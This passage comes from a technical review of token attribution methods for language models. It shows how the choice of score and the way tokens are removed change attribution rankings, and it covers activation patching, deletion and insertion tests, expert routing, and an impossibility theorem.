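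The simple voting rule makes exact Shapley values practical to compute. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy 11% to 23% higher than earlier methods on two datasets that test attribution for particular words. But the Shapley values explain the vote, not the language model's own probability. A context token can get a positive value only if it is identical to the response token, so the method suits names and numbers that the model copied. If the context contains "twelve" and the model outputs "12", "twelve" gets no credit.

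Separate scores for every token are also harder for the reader to interpret. Monteiro Paes and colleagues criticise one of SHAP's methods because it gives each part of the prompt many scores, which mean little until the user chooses an output token. ContextCite is a compromise, since the user can select a phrase such as "2.1 million residents" and get one score per source for that phrase.

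## Whether the choice of score changes the explanation

The probability, log-probability and log-odds of a target token always rise and fall together, so they rank the tokens of a prefix in the same order if a method alters each token once or uses the gradient at a single point. The order can change when a method combines the effects of many alterations, as Shapley values, linear fits and integrated gradients do, because the three scores weight those effects differently. The raw logit can produce a different order under any method because it does not depend on the competing tokens' logits.

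### Four gradients

Write $L$ for the target's log-odds. The factor behind saturation, $p_t(1-p_t)$, converts a small change in $L$ into a change in probability. For log-probability the factor is $1-p_t$, because a small change in log *p* equals the change in *p* divided by *p*. The gradients of the four scores are therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{logit:}\quad & \nabla u_t\\
\text{log-odds:}\quad & \nabla L=\nabla u_t-\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{p_j}{1-p_t}\nabla u_j\\
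\text{log-probability:}\quad & \nabla\log p_t=(1-p_t)\,\nabla L\\
\text{probability:}\quad & \nabla p_t=p_t(1-p_t)\,\nabla L
\end{aligned}$$

For "Paris", with a probability of 0.8945, the last two multipliers are 0.106 and 0.094. Both are positive and the same for every token in the prefix, so gradient norm and gradient × input give the same order, signs and proportions on all three scales. For example, if "France" gets twice as much attribution as "capital" in log-odds, it also gets twice as much in probability.

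The choice of score doesn't change how prompt words rank by gradient for a single prediction, but it can when an analyst averages gradients over several predictions. Suppose a response has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99. In log-odds, the two gradients have equal weight. Switching to probability multiplies them by 0.25 and 0.0099, so the uncertain token counts about 25 times as much as the near-certain one. In log-probability, it counts 50 times as much. A prompt word that matters mainly to the near-certain token could therefore rank first in log-odds and last on the other two scales.

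### Removing one token at a time

Leave-one-out subtracts the score after each removal from the same starting score. Any score that increases with probability, including log-probability and log-odds, therefore ranks the tokens in the same order. In the Paris example, the probability of "Paris" is 0.53 without "France" and 0.76 without "capital", so "France" ranks above "capital" under all of these scores.

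The proportions do change. "France" receives twice as much as "capital" in log-odds, but 2.6 times as much in probability.

The choice of score can also change the order of tokens ranked by the size of their effect, ignoring sign. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.70 without one word and rises to 0.99 without another. The supporting word has the larger effect in probability (0.20 against 0.09), but the opposing word has the larger effect in log-odds (2.40 against 1.35).

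### The raw logit

The logit isn't a function of the target's probability, so none of these guarantees apply to it, and even the sign of a word's score can be wrong. Suppose removing a word lowers the logit of "Paris" by 1 and the other three logits by 2. The word scores +1 in logits, as if it supported "Paris". But removing it raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.89 to 0.96, so its score in log-odds is −1.

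*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) turns this into a general objection. Adding the same function of the input to all of a network's logits leaves the probabilities and their gradients unchanged, because softmax cancels the addition, but it can turn the gradient of each logit into almost anything. The paper concludes that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own. It leaves open why logit gradients look so informative in ordinary networks if they can be arbitrary.

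*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes such a change to an image classifier. The altered network gives the same outputs, but its logits depend strongly on units in one corner of an internal layer. This badly distorts heatmaps meant to locate a soccer ball when they are computed from logits, but doesn't change those computed from probabilities.

GPT-2 has a similar problem without any tampering. *Every Component Is a Lookup* tested AttnLRP, a method that passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the input tokens. With GPT-2's raw target logit as the score, the contributions had a negative sum in 99.5% of examples, which inverted the heatmaps, and the method's faithfulness score was only 6%. The large negative offset in GPT-2's logits caused this. A constant offset like this would not affect leave-one-out, because it cancels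 when the analyst subtracts one run's score from another's, though a shift that varies with the input would not cancel.

### A reversal in Shapley values

Shapley values average a token's effect over many combinations of other tokens, and that average can depend on the scale used. Suppose a prefix has three removable tokens, $i$, $j$ and $k$. The target's probability is 0.50 with $i$ alone, 0.40 with $j$ alone, 0.95 with $i$ and $k$, and 0.99 with $j$ and $k$.

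To find out which of $i$ and $j$ has the higher Shapley value, we can subtract one formula from the other. The scores with both tokens present, or with neither, cancel, which leaves

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\tfrac12\bigl[v(i)-v(j)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(i,k)-v(j,k)\bigr]$$

| Score | Lead of *i* over *j* without *k* | Lead of *i* over *j* with *k* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
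| Log-probability | +0.22 | −0.04 | +0.09 |
| Log-odds | +0.41 | −1.65 | −0.62 |

Token $i$ has the higher value in probability and log-probability, and $j$ has the higher value in log-odds. Under all three scores, $i$ helps the target more when $k$ is absent, and $j$ helps it more when $k$ is present. The scores differ only in the size they give each difference. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds four percentage points but raises the odds from 19 to 99, so this increase dominates the average in log-odds.

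Linear surrogate models have the same problem. An ordinary least-squares fit to all eight combinations of the three tokens gives exactly the same gaps between the weights of $i$ and $j$ as the table.

If the target is more probable with $i$ than with $j$, whichever other tokens are present, then $i$ has the higher Shapley value under any increasing score, so changing the score cannot reverse their order. With only two removable tokens, such as "France" and "capital", there is a single comparison, so the order cannot change. The general condition probably explains why Delaunay's rankings of planted code words were almost the same in probability and log-odds, since a code word that triggers the answer will rarely raise the answer's probability less than an ordinary word would.

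Even with only two tokens, a Shapley value can have one sign in probability and the opposite sign in log-odds. Suppose a word lowers the target's probability from 0.50 to 0.40 on its own, but raises it from 0.95 to 0.99 when a second word is present. Its Shapley value is −0.03 in probability and +0.62 in log-odds, so whether a reader concludes that the word counted for or against the target depends on the score.

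### Averaging over replacements

Some methods replace an absent token with several alternatives and average the resulting scores, which can also make the log-odds and probability scales disagree. Suppose a model's log-odds start at 1 and a feature changes them by −3, 0 or +3, equally often. If the feature is unknown, the average log-odds are 1 and the average probability is 0.61. If we learn that the feature contributes 0, the log-odds are still 1, but the probability is now 0.73. The feature is therefore credited with 0 in log-odds and 0.12 in probability, and the gain in probability comes entirely from removing uncertainty.

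Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied this effect in logistic regression, where the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features. As with naive Bayes, a feature's Shapley value in log-odds is its own term in that sum minus the term's average. In probability, it also depends on the values of the other features and on how much all of them vary.

A simulation covered a million two-feature cases for each of several settings. When the features changed the log-odds by typical amounts of 2 and 1, the Shapley values in log-odds and probability had opposite signs in 6.5% of cases, and the most important feature differed in 3.5%. These figures rose to 10.7% and 5.5% when the model favoured one answer, with average log-odds of 1. With typical effects of only 0.02 and 0.01, there was almost no disagreement, because the probability curve is nearly straight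 over such a short stretch. Contributions of 1 to 5 are common in language models, as SHAP's unicorn example shows, so the results for larger effects are more relevant. However, the simulation doesn't measure how often real prompts produce a disagreement.

An analyst can avoid this problem by averaging the probabilities before converting to log-odds. The leave-one-out ranking by log-odds then matches the ranking by average probability, which isn't guaranteed if the analyst averages the log-odds instead.

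### Integrated gradients

Along the path that integrated gradients follow, the gradients of log-odds, log-probability and probability point in the same direction at every step, but the multipliers change as the target's probability changes. With the same notation as before, the attribution for one number in the input is

$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 w(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $w$ is 1 for log-odds, $1-p_t$ for log-probability and $p_t(1-p_t)$ for probability. Log-odds give every part of the path the same weight. Log-probability gives the most weight to the parts where the target is unlikely, and probability to the parts where its chance is close to one half.

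Suppose that, along the path, "France" first raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.005 to 0.10, and then "capital" raises it from 0.10 to 0.95. The attributions are:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.095 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| capital | 0.850 | 2.25 | 5.14 |

"France" comes first in log-probability, and "capital" comes first on the other two scales.

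Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much the choice of score matters in practice. The model OLMoE-1B-7B wrote answers of up to 16 tokens to 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset. Nguyen ran integrated gradients on the logit, log-probability and probability of the same tokens, then compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

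| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

These are large differences. On average, fewer than half of the top five tokens for log-probability were also in the top five for probability. For comparison, the correlation was 0.63 when Nguyen kept the score the same but stopped giving credit to text the model had already written.

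Nguyen did not test log-odds, and a figure for it can't be worked out from the table. The formula suggests that a log-odds ranking would be close to the log-probability ranking if the target stays unlikely along most of the path, and would differ more if the target is nearly certain along much of it.

The lowest correlation is between log-probability and probability, even though their gradients are parallel at every point. Their disagreement must therefore come from the different weighting along the path, from combining several answer tokens, or from numerical error. Numerical error is a serious possibility because OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. As the input moves along the path, the router switches between sub-networks, which causes jumps in the output that gradients don't capture.

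Nguyen measured the damage to completeness on 60 of the questions by comparing the sum of the attributions with the actual change in the logit. The median gap was 56% of the change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the router's choices to those it made for the real text, the gap with 200 steps fell to 17%.

The rankings still reflected the tokens' effect on the score. When Nguyen removed tokens in order of attribution, the score fell faster than with random orders for 91% of the target tokens. But part of the disagreement between scores may be specific to this type of model. Repeating the comparison with fixed routing, or on a model without a router, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

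### Evidence from activation patching

Much of the practical advice about scores comes from research on activation patching, which measures the importance of parts of the network instead of tokens in the prefix. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal states.
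2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the state of one component with the saved one, and measure how far this restores the answer "Paris".

Researchers compared the probability of the correct answer with the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers by patching feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL at different positions in a landmark's name. An influential earlier study had concluded that the model recalls facts mainly at the last token of the name. When the researchers corrupted the prompt by substituting another landmark, patching the last token had 4.33 times the total effect of patching the middle tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token looked more important by probability and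 the middle tokens looked more important by logit difference.

Using probability as the score also missed components that worked against the correct answer. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", two attention heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name, "Mary". In the corrupted run, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, slightly less than the 0.027 needed for detection. Using the logit difference revealed both heads. Log-odds against all other tokens have no lower bound. For example, a fall in probability from 0.030 to 0.008 lowers the log-odds by 1.34.

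These results are consistent with the argument about removing one token at a time. For the same reason as in that argument, probability and log-odds would rank components identically if each component were patched alone in a single prompt. But Zhang and Nanda averaged over many prompts and added up effects over layers, and a logit difference also depends on a second token. Each of these differences can change the ranking.

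Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise researchers to compute several scores, since this takes little extra work, and to trust the logit difference most when the scores disagree, mainly because components add to the logits. The same addition of 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have done. Log-probability has a related weakness, saturation. They call the raw logit somewhat unprincipled, although it tends to work in practice.

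They also warn that a patch that simply damages the model can look like an improvement under the logit difference, because the corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability and the damage can lower that answer's logit. Their comparison doesn't include log-odds against all other tokens. Log-odds would avoid saturation, but unlike the logit difference, they would also rise when a component raises the logits of all names equally.

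Later studies have mostly kept the logit difference or used it alongside another score. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports both logits and probabilities for multiple-choice questions. Logits show which components push an answer down, while probabilities show how an answer compares with the rest of the vocabulary and make models easier to compare. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the correct answer's logit relative to the average of all four options, because some components help only by lowering the wrong answers' logits. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) traces the target's logit alone and notes that this misses components that suppress an answer.

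Sometimes the choice of score hardly changes the explanation. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studied how adding a vector to a model's internal states changes whether it refuses a request, and found similar results with logit difference and a score based on KL divergence. *Weight Patching* (2026) identified almost the same attention heads and neurons as important with KL divergence as with a measure of similarity between internal states. These comparisons suggest that a few components with very large effects will stand out on most scores. They provide less evidence about whether the order of components with moderate effects would stay the same.

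### Unreliable methods or different questions

These disagreements could mean that attribution is unreliable. Probability, log-probability and log-odds contain the same information about the target, since each can be converted into the others. Someone who asks which word mattered most has no particular scale in mind, so an answer that changes with the scale looks arbitrary. Kumar and Chandran call it counter-intuitive that a feature's attributions can have opposite signs for two outcomes that rise and fall together.

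The other reading is that each score measures something different. Nguyen argues that an attribution has no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies the score, the output to explain, what stays constant, how the model generates text and which tokens can receive credit. On this view, two attributions with different scores don't contradict each other. Similarly, two correct averages can rank the same towns differently. One town can have a higher average income than another but a lower average logarithm of income if a few residents earn most of its income.

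The Shapley example supports the second reading. The scores differed only in how they weighted the combinations of tokens, and the weights have a clear meaning as percentage points, proportional changes in probability, or changes in odds. Kumar and Chandran therefore recommend choosing the score according to its use. A bank that estimates how many borrowers will default should explain the probability, while a bank that explains a rejected application should explain the decision to accept or reject. For a language model, someone who wants to make an unwanted word appear less often has a reason to use probability. Someone who wants to know why greedy decoding chose a word could instead measure whether that word remains the top choice.

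The second reading doesn't justify using the raw logit. Two networks that give identical probabilities for every text can have different logit attributions, so the difference can't come from how they choose words. Numerical error is still error under this reading, and Nguyen's experiment may contain a good deal of it. Anyone can explain away a disagreement by saying that the questions were different, so that claim needs checking.

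With Shapley values and linear fits, the analyst can compare the rankings under all three scores without extra runs of the model, because each run returns the target's probability and the scores can be computed from it. If two tokens swap ranks, the same runs show whether each token was ahead in some combinations, as $i$ and $j$ were, or whether a few small, noisy differences caused the swap. If the order is the same under all three scores, a reader doesn't need to choose between them to know which token ranks higher.

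## How tokens are removed from the prefix, and how the result is tested

To measure how much a prediction depends on a word, an analyst compares the target token's score with and without that word in the prefix. But language models learn from complete text, and the altered prefix is often unlike anything in their training data. The score may therefore change because the word is gone or because the remaining text is unusual. Every way of removing a token has some form of this problem. Most tests of attributions also remove tokens, so they can repeat a method's errors and fail to reveal them.

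### Predictions from incomplete text

"Without this token" can mean that the token is unknown or that the text never contained it, a distinction that Vafa, Deng and colleagues draw in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021). If the second token of a three-token text is unknown, the correct prediction for the third is an average over everything the second could have been:

$$p(y_3\mid y_1)=\sum_k f(y_3\mid y_1,k)\,f(k\mid y_1)$$

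Here $f$ is the model's output and $k$ ranges over the vocabulary. Computing the average takes one model run per possible token, so analysts usually give the model the shortened text and use $f(y_3\mid y_1)$ instead. Ordinary training does not ensure that this value matches the average, because it uses only complete prefixes.

They can differ sharply in GPT-2. The model makes reasonable predictions after a text that consists only of the word "the". But when Vafa and colleagues gave that "the" a later position, as if the tokens before it were missing, the model's top prediction was another "the". An attribution that relies on such runs partly measures this malfunction.

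They also trained small models on artificial texts, each with 17 random zeros and ones, an equals sign and a final digit that matches the majority. If only three of the 17 digits are visible and all are ones, the correct probability that the last digit is a one is 0.79, since the 14 hidden digits could still make zeros the majority. Models trained only on complete texts did not account for the uncertainty from hidden digits.

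### Ways to remove a token

The table shows how seven methods would remove "France" from "The capital of France is".

| Method | What the model processes | Positions of later tokens | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The capital of is" | Shift by one | Broken grammar |
| Attention mask | The full text, with "France" hidden from other tokens | Unchanged | A gap that ordinary text never has |
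| Placeholder | "The capital of _ is" | Usually unchanged | The placeholder has effects of its own |
| Zero embedding | A list of zeros in place of "France" | Unchanged | No real token has this embedding |
| Random token | "The capital of seventeen is" | Unchanged | Broken grammar and a new meaning |
| Plausible substitute | "The capital of Italy is" | Unchanged if it has as many tokens | Measures "France" relative to "Italy" |
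| Subtraction inside the model | The full text | Unchanged | Other calculations still depend on "France" |

With every method except the last, the model recomputes its internal states for all later tokens, so the state for "is" no longer carries information from "France" but may carry some from whatever replaced it.

Deletion also changes the length of the text. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) warn that changing the number or position of tokens can affect an explanation directly, as well as by changing the text's meaning. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) asked models to choose between two flights by answering "A" or "B". Adding four invisible characters after the question raised one model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, so there is little reason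 to expect an underscore or an ellipsis to be neutral.

Mohammadi used underscores as placeholders to divide the log-odds of "A" against "B" among the 49 words and other pieces of the flight question. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the prices and travel times received a median of 19.1% of the credit, ignoring signs, across 16 versions of the question. Replacing the underscores with empty strings or random tokens, or changing the scale of the score, kept the median between 16.4% and 24.6%. The overall share is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the scores of individual words can change a lot even when the total is stable.

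Replacing a token with a plausible substitute keeps the grammar intact, but the substitute has to be chosen. One option is to pick a word whose embedding lies within some distance of the original's. In "My sister went to the park and saw a", this might replace "park" with "school" as a close substitute or "basement" as a distant one. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady note that the distance limit is subjective and consider the choice of replacement an unsolved problem. The choice affects what the attribution can reveal, since replacing "France" with "Italy" gives no credit for anything the two words share, such as both being countries.

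Mohammadi also tried a version that removes no text. Its players are ten edits that keep the meaning, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at", and one real price change. All 2,048 combinations are complete questions that a person could have written. This avoids unfamiliar text almost entirely, but it explains why the model's output differs between two versions of a question rather than why the model gives its answer to one of them.

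### Subtracting a token's contribution

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, leave the text alone and subtract a token's contribution from the logits:

1. Run the model on the full text and record its attention weights, its normalisation factors and the slope of each unit's response in the feed-forward blocks.
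2. Hold these values fixed. Every remaining operation is then linear, so the network's state at each position splits into one part per input token, plus a remainder that belongs to no token.
3. Carry the parts through all the layers, and convert each final part into contributions to the logits.
4. Subtract one token's contributions from the logits and apply softmax.

With $z$ for the list of all logits and $z'_k$ for the contributions of token $k$, the new distribution is

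$$P_{\setminus k}=\mathrm{softmax}(z-z'_k)$$

Suppose "France" contributes 2 to the logit of "Paris", 1 to "Lyon", 0 to "the" and −1 to "a". Subtracting these amounts changes the logits from 5, 2, 2 and 1 to 3, 1, 2 and 2, and the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.89 to 0.53. Oh and Schuler score "France" by the fall in the log-probability of "Paris", here 0.74 bits. One run of the model scores every token in the prefix, but it takes more computation than a usual run. Unlike ALTI-Logit, the method also traces what the feed-forward blocks add.

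The parts add up exactly to the real logits. But subtracting a token's part doesn't show what the model would predict without that token, because the attention weights and slopes come from a run that included it. For example, if "France" caused an attention head to focus on "capital", that focus remains after the subtraction.

Oh and Schuler used the method to find which words most affect the predictions of OPT, a model with 125 million parameters. The strongest predictor of a high score was how often the word occurs together with the predicted word, as "medical" does with "hospital". High-scoring words had a direct grammatical link to the predicted word 56% of the time, compared with 29% for words chosen at random from the same sentence. High scores were poor at identifying what a pronoun refers to. For personal pronouns, the top-scoring word belonged to an earlier mention of the same person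 or thing in 27% of cases, while choosing the most recent pronoun succeeded in 37%.

### Averaging over substitutes

Averaging over several substitutes reduces the influence of any single one, but the result depends on whether the analyst averages probabilities or log-odds. Suppose a target has a probability of 0.90 after the real prefix, and two equally likely substitutes for one of the words give it 0.99 and 0.50. The mean of these two probabilities is 0.745, which has log-odds of 1.07. Their separate log-odds are 4.60 and 0, with a mean of 2.30. The real prefix has log-odds of 2.20, so the original word scores +1.13 with averaged probabilities and −0.10 with averaged log-odds. The sign changes because the substitute that makes the target nearly certain dominates the average of the log-odds.

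Bayes' rule favours averaging probabilities. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, study weight of evidence in predictions of loan default. In a paper from October 2026, they prove that Shapley values match the weight of evidence, averaged over all orders in which the features could arrive, under three conditions:

1. The model's probabilities are the true ones.
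2. The values that replace missing features follow their actual distribution, given the features that are present.
3. The averaging uses probabilities, and the conversion to log-odds comes afterwards.

If $x_S$ denotes the known features, $f^*$ the true log-odds and $\sigma$ the function that turns log-odds into a probability, the score of a set of features $S$ is then

$$v(S)=\mathrm{logit}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma(f^*(X))\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

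where logit is the statistical function $\log(p/(1-p))$. These conditions are sufficient, but Sudjianto and Burakov don't claim that they are necessary. Using one fixed replacement, or drawing replacements without regard to the rest of the text, generally gives different values.

Most language-model attributions fail the second condition because they use ellipses, zeros or deletions instead of drawing from the words that could have stood there. The first condition also fails if "true" refers to language as people use it, but an analyst who wants to explain the model can use the model's own predictions to define the distribution. The probabilistic attribution score of Shilpika and colleagues does this for one missing token at a time.

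### Split words and tokens without content

Removing one token of a split word can leave nonsense, or leave enough for the model to guess the rest. Suppose the log-odds of a target are 3.0 with "Krusty" in the prefix, 2.6 without "Kr", 2.2 without "usty" and −1.0 without either. Leave-one-out gives the two tokens scores of 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.2, but removing the whole word lowers the log-odds by 4.0.

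Oh and Schuler avoid this by subtracting all the tokens of a word together. In *SyntaxShap*, Amara and colleagues instead give each token of a split word the same place in the sentence's grammatical structure and score the tokens separately. Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, add up the scores of a word's tokens to compare the totals with brain recordings of people listening to stories. Adding is safest when the tokens don't overlap in the information they give the model, which is rarely true within a word.

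Merging pieces into larger groups can change the conclusion. When Mohammadi merged the 49 pieces of the flight question into ten phrases, the phrases containing prices and travel times had a 40.8% share, compared with 19.1% for the prices and times alone, because each phrase also received the credit of the words around the value. When Mohammadi kept the four values separate and merged everything else into one piece, the values had a 64.7% share. The merged piece had a small share because the positive and negative effects of its words cancelled.

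Some tokens get credit although they have no content, such as the markers that chat systems put at the start of the text and around each message. In Nguyen's integrated-gradients experiment on OLMoE, these formatting tokens received 36% of the total absolute attribution, and much of that went to the start marker. Researchers call a token like the start marker an attention sink. Each attention head distributes a fixed total of attention, and the attention not needed for other tokens often goes to the first one.

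Credit given to the start marker isn't necessarily wrong, since the model may work badly without it, but it doesn't show which words shaped the answer. The analyst can keep such tokens in place in every altered version of the prefix, so that they receive no credit and the other scores still add up to a meaningful total. If the analyst only hides their scores after the calculation, the remaining scores won't add up correctly.

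### Deletion, insertion and fidelity

A deletion test removes tokens in order of attribution, highest first, and records the score after each step. A good ranking makes the score fall early. An insertion test starts with none of the tokens and adds them in the same order, so a good ranking makes the score rise early. In the Paris example, removing "France" first lowers the log-odds from 2.14 to 0.14, while removing "capital" first lowers them only to 1.14. Removing both tokens gives −2.86. From there, adding "France" first raises the log-odds to 1.14, while adding "capital" first raises them only to 0.14. Both tests therefore favour ranking "France" first.

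The tests can also disagree. If two words state the same fact, removing one may change almost nothing, while adding one to an empty prefix may change a lot.

Fidelity, as Amara and colleagues define it, is the average fall in the chosen token's probability when only the highest-ranked words remain, for example the top half. A smaller fall is better. Because a sentence often has several good continuations, they add two measures that look at more of the distribution. One adds up the falls in probability for the ten tokens that were originally most likely. The other is the share of the top $K$ tokens that stay in the top $K$:

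$$\mathrm{acc@}K=\frac{|\text{top }K\text{ before}\;\cap\;\text{top }K\text{ after}|}{K}$$

This second measure doesn't change when tokens are reordered within the top $K$, and it gives a token with a probability of 0.001 the same weight as one with 0.9.

Nguyen's integrated-gradients rankings beat random orders on 91% of targets in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test. Each test altered up to 12 tokens and compared the ranking with five random orders. The results show that the attributions contain information, but random order is a weak baseline. Rahimi and colleagues caution that a token's score may simply reflect how close it is to the predicted word, so ranking the latest tokens first would be a stronger baseline.

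### SyntaxShap and the case of the ignored "not"

SyntaxShap (2024) was an early attempt to adapt Shapley values to next-token prediction. It arranges a sentence as a tree, usually with the main verb at the top and the words that depend on it below. It uses only sets that contain every word above some level and any selection of words from that level. A word's score is the average change in the target token's probability when the word is added to these sets. In an eight-word sentence with one, three and four words on its three levels, a word at the bottom is added to 16 sets instead of the 128 that ordinary Shapley values require. A variant, SyntaxShap-W, gives more weight to words near the top.

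Amara and colleagues tested the method on sentences of at most 15 tokens. The table shows results for a collection of general statements, such as "Studio executive is an employee of a film". Each number is the total fall in probability for the ten most likely tokens when half of the words remained, so lower is better.

| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.711 | 0.572 |
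| LIME | 0.689 | 0.590 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.760 | 0.257 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.786 | 0.283 |
| Partition (a faster SHAP method) | 0.708 | 0.546 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.638 | 0.350 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.674 | 0.429 |

On GPT-2, leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values did better than SyntaxShap. On Mistral, SyntaxShap did best and the other two did worse than a random ranking, which casts doubt on how well they, or the test, worked with that model. The way words were removed made less difference. Replacing them with random tokens instead of masking attention gave slightly worse results on GPT-2 and similar ones on Mistral, and the order of the methods stayed the same.

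Amara and colleagues also looked at 22 sentences in which Mistral's next word ignored a negation, as in "A father is not a father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of these cases, although a person might expect it to matter little because the prediction doesn't reflect it. They conclude that faithful explanations can conflict with human expectations.

That conclusion is reasonable, although 22 short sentences are little evidence. An attribution measures how much a word raised the probability of the prediction, not whether the model used the word correctly. The word "not" may make "father" more likely because people seldom write "A father is a father", so a high score for "not" doesn't show that the model understood the negation.

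### Completeness and expert routing

Attributions are complete if they add up to the total change in score. Completeness is easy to check, but it doesn't show that the right tokens received the credit. In SHAP's unicorn example, giving each of the 15 tokens about 0.64 would account for the whole difference of 9.66 without showing which tokens affected the score.

A ranking can be useful even when completeness fails. In Nguyen's experiment, the sums of the attributions were far from the actual change in the logit, but the same method's rankings passed the deletion and insertion tests on most targets. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with success in those tests (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion).

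The main cause of the gap was OLMoE's router, which picks the sub-networks, or experts, that process each token. A small change in the input can make the router switch experts, which makes the output jump. Integrated gradients add up slopes, and a jump has no slope, so the sum leaves out its effect. When Nguyen fixed the choice of experts to the one made for the real text, the median gap fell steadily as the number of steps rose, from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. With 50 steps, fixing the experts made the gap smaller on all 60 questions. To rule out a programming error, he checked the code on a linear model, where it was accurate to within 0.001%.

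Two other models with routers, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, also had large, unstable gaps. Holding their routers fixed changed the gaps considerably but did not bring them close to zero. It also means that the model used along the path differs from the one that would normally process those inputs, so the attribution leaves out any effect a word has through the choice of experts.

For comparison, Nguyen tested Steerling-8B, which fills in masked words in an order it determines during generation. Its gap generally shrank with more steps, reaching 13% with 2,048 steps in one version. Steerling differs from OLMoE in size, design and training data, so the comparison doesn't prove that routing explains their different results.

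### Testing a method with its own operation

A deletion test favours methods that use deletion. The token with the highest leave-one-out score is by definition the one whose removal lowers the target token's log-odds most, so no other ranking can do better on the first step of a deletion test that also measures log-odds and removes tokens in the same way.

A deletion test can also confirm a misleading score. Suppose deleting "of" from "The capital of France is" leaves text so unusual that the model gives "Paris" a low probability. Leave-one-out then gives "of" a high score, and the deletion test confirms it, because both correctly measure the effect of deleting the word. But in the original sentence, "of" may do little to favour "Paris" over other words.

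Nguyen argues that a test should use the same score as the attribution and alter only the tokens that could receive credit, because otherwise it tests the answer to a different question. The test can still remove tokens in a different way. For example, an analyst can use the log-odds of "Paris" as the score throughout, compute attributions by deleting tokens, and test them by replacing tokens with plausible substitutes. If the ranking still does well, broken grammar is less likely to explain its success. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's rewriting test and Delaunay's planted code words are more independent checks. The code words are more independent because the experimenter knows the right answer in advance.

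### An impossibility theorem

People often use an attribution to predict what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that, for some common methods, this can be no more reliable than guessing. In their setting, a user sees only the attribution and has to choose between two claims about the model near the current input, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising this feature lowers the output". The user's rule has to work for every model that fits either claim. The result holds under these conditions:

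1. The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.
2. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range.
3. The set of possible models is rich enough to contain many functions made of straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

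A model that is a sum of one function per feature shows why. Linearity and completeness then force the attribution of feature $j$ to be

$$f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\,f_j(X_j)$$

where $X_j$ is the feature's value under the baseline. This formula compares the height of the function at the current value with its average height at the baseline. It doesn't contain the slope at the current value. If $f_j$ is 0 at the baseline and 2 at the current value, the attribution is 2 whether the function is rising or falling there.

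This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that attributions usually mislead. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in a mathematical analysis of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. The ordinary gradient does better for very small changes, because it measures the slope directly. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs and observing what happens.

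The theorem assumes continuous inputs, but tokens are discrete. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, which would cover replacing a token with any other in the vocabulary. It would not cover marking a token as simply present or absent, which allows only two values, but Shapley values can mislead there too. In the Paris example, "France" has a Shapley value of 3 and "capital" 2, and removing "France" lowers the log-odds by 2. Suppose instead that the log-odds were still −2.86 with neither word and 2.14 with both, but 3.14 with "France" alone and 2.14 with "capital" alone. The Shapley values would again be 3 and 2, yet removing "France" from the full prefix would change nothing. The direct way to find the effect of removing "France" is to remove it and recompute the log-odds.

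Nguyen points out that integrated gradients aren't complete on OLMoE, so the theorem doesn't apply to them there, but this doesn't make them reliable.

### Training on incomplete prefixes

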